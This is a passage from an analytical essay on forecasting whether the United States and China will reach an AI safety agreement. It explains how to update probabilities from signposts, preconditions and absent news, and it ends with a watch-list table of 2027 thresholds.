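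Multiplying the ratios is a fair approximation for signposts with mostly separate causes. A federal power to audit and stop models has a ratio of about 2, and parallel tests of the same model by American and Chinese bodies have a ratio of 5. Together they would raise a 5% forecast to about 35%. That is probably a little high, since another serious accident could produce both.

### Signs that must come first

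Some events have to happen before any agreement can. If such an event has a 20% chance of happening when no agreement is coming, seeing it raises a 5% forecast to 21%. If the last useful date passes without it, the forecast falls to zero. Suppose another event would help but isn't required, and has a 60% chance of happening when an agreement is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Seeing it raises the 5% forecast to 14%, and its absence lowers the forecast to 2.6%.

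Few signposts are necessary for an agreement. Officials from both countries must at some point work on a common text. Both leaders must also accept obligations for their own countries, which Trump has shown no sign of doing. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom Brookings quotes, wants a deal that includes "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", and even that would be a large change.

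Verification is necessary only for some agreements. Scher and colleagues make it central to their draft because the parties would not trust each other, but with much weaker checks, two governments could still sign a binding agreement to report large training runs. A federal AI law, company support and a scientific consensus are helpful but not necessary. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment*, written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre, is a forecast of whether the United States and China will both become alarmed about AI in time for an agreement to matter. Alarm on both sides may well be necessary for strict limits, but it isn't obviously necessary for a reporting duty.

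The last useful date is also hard to determine. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days, though after years of earlier talks. A forecaster should therefore lower the forecast gradually as a deadline approaches without a text, and set it to zero only when nobody could finish in time.

An agreement can't be more likely than an event it requires. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance to the United States restricting computing capacity before 2050. A year earlier, Metaculus forecasters had given the same chance to the United States and China joining, by 2040, a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The two figures are compatible because a treaty that only monitored development would count. Someone who thinks a treaty must restrict computing should change one of them.

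### Bad news and silence

Bad signs overlap as much as good ones. Within a month, a crisis over Taiwan could bring new chip controls, a cancelled summit and China's suspension of the AI dialogue. In the thaw example, if all five signs fail to appear, multiplying would lower the forecast to about 0.2%, while the correct figure is 1.5%. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes a similar mixture after Shenzhen, where new chip curbs, unfinished tariff cuts and changing politics in Washington all threaten the same détente.

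A lack of news is evidence against an event only to the extent that the event would have been reported. The lack of news about a November round of the AI dialogue justified a cut from 5% to 3.7%, but another quiet week does not justify another cut that large. If a report in January shows that the round took place, the forecaster should replace 3.7% with 6.6%, the figure for a confirmed meeting.

People who hope for an agreement are more likely to notice a hug than a meeting that didn't happen. In the thaw example, if two of the five signs appear and three don't, someone who notices only the two raises her forecast from 5% to 11%. The correct figure is 2.6%, because the three missing signs outweigh the two that appeared. People who expect the talks to fail can make the opposite mistake. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) put both discouraging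 and encouraging news from the Shenzhen meeting in its headline, so each group could find support there. The simplest protection is to score every listed sign on a fixed date, including those that nobody wrote about.

### Borrowing from published questions

Forecasting sites have already written some thresholds. One question listed on Mantic is whether official US–China talks will produce a commitment to a shared safety benchmark. The document must refer to a specific set of tests, and a vague agreement to "work toward safety" doesn't count. Another question requires a moratorium on frontier AI to be binding or enforced, but coordinated national policies would be enough, so the answer could be yes without a treaty.

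Popular questions are not always good signposts. McCaslin and colleagues found that questions they developed from expert interviews, with answers due by 2030, were on average nine times as informative about AI risk as the popular ones they compared. In July 2026, Metaculus put the chance of a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029 at 35%. The question requires only three G7 countries, so it could resolve yes without either the United States or China. Its list of key factors marks possible American opposition to AI safety agreements as making the organization less likely, and American opposition to international oversight as making it more likely. Each tag may have an explanation, but a signpost is useful only if people can agree beforehand which way it should move the forecast. The Metaculus forecast was 40% in October 2025. The shorter time left could explain a fall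 of that size, but other news may have contributed.

### A watch-list for 2027

The first check is the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Both governments had already planned the meeting, so this news changes the forecast almost not at all. If both announced a new AI commitment in matching words, that would be a modest reason to raise the forecast.

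The chances below are rough judgements, and each row starts separately from 5%. Governments may move some of the meetings.

| By | Threshold | Mainly evidence about | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | If met | If not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Washington or Beijing lets its part of the trade truce lapse | Relations | 10% / 15% | Down to 3.4% | Up to 5.3% |
| 31 March | Both governments confirm a second round of the AI dialogue or publish a date for one | Relations | 85% / 50% | Up to 8.2% | Down to 1.6% |
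| 30 April | A bill in Congress would let regulators match an international computing limit or admit foreign inspectors | Legal capacity | 15% / 5% | Up to 14% | Down to 4.5% |
| 22 June | Both countries sign a Geneva summit text that gives governments a dated task on severe AI risks | Political will | 15% / 8% | Up to 9.0% | Down to 4.6% |
| 30 June | Both publish matching rules that define an AI incident, set a reporting deadline and bind their companies | Political will | 30% / 5% | Up to 24% | Down to 3.7% |
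| 1 September | Named officials from both are working on AI standards for the Manchester G20 in November | Political will | 20% / 8% | Up to 12% | Down to 4.4% |
| 31 December | Public bodies in both countries test the same model and publish comparable results | Feasibility and will | 25% / 5% | Up to 21% | Down to 4.0% |
| 31 December | Both announce a joint trial of monitoring equipment in working data centres | Feasibility and will | 8% / 0.8% | Up to 34% | Down to 4.7% |
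| 31 December | A federal law lets the US government audit and stop frontier models | Legal capacity | 25% / 12% | Up to 9.9% | Down to 4.3% |
| 31 December | Both publish an exchange of a chip control for an AI commitment | Political will | 20% / 2% | Up to 34% | Down to 4.1% |
| 31 December | Nvidia or Meta backs binding international limits on training | Domestic opposition | 15% / 3% | Up to 21% | Down to 4.4% |
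| 31 December | The United States backs either international scientific assessment | American will | 30% / 12% | Up to 12% | Down to 4.0% |
| 31 December | The United States penalises countries for joining WAICO | Relations | 10% / 20% | Down to 2.6% | Up to 5.6% |

When events from several rows about relations or political will happen, it is safest to use only the strongest one. If the governments confirm a second round in March and publish incident rules in June, the forecast should be about 24%. Multiplying would give 35%, which is too high because the governments could hardly have written the rules without meeting. A forecast with a fixed end date should also fall a little during the year as time passes, and part of the reduction in the "not met" column already accounts for that fall.
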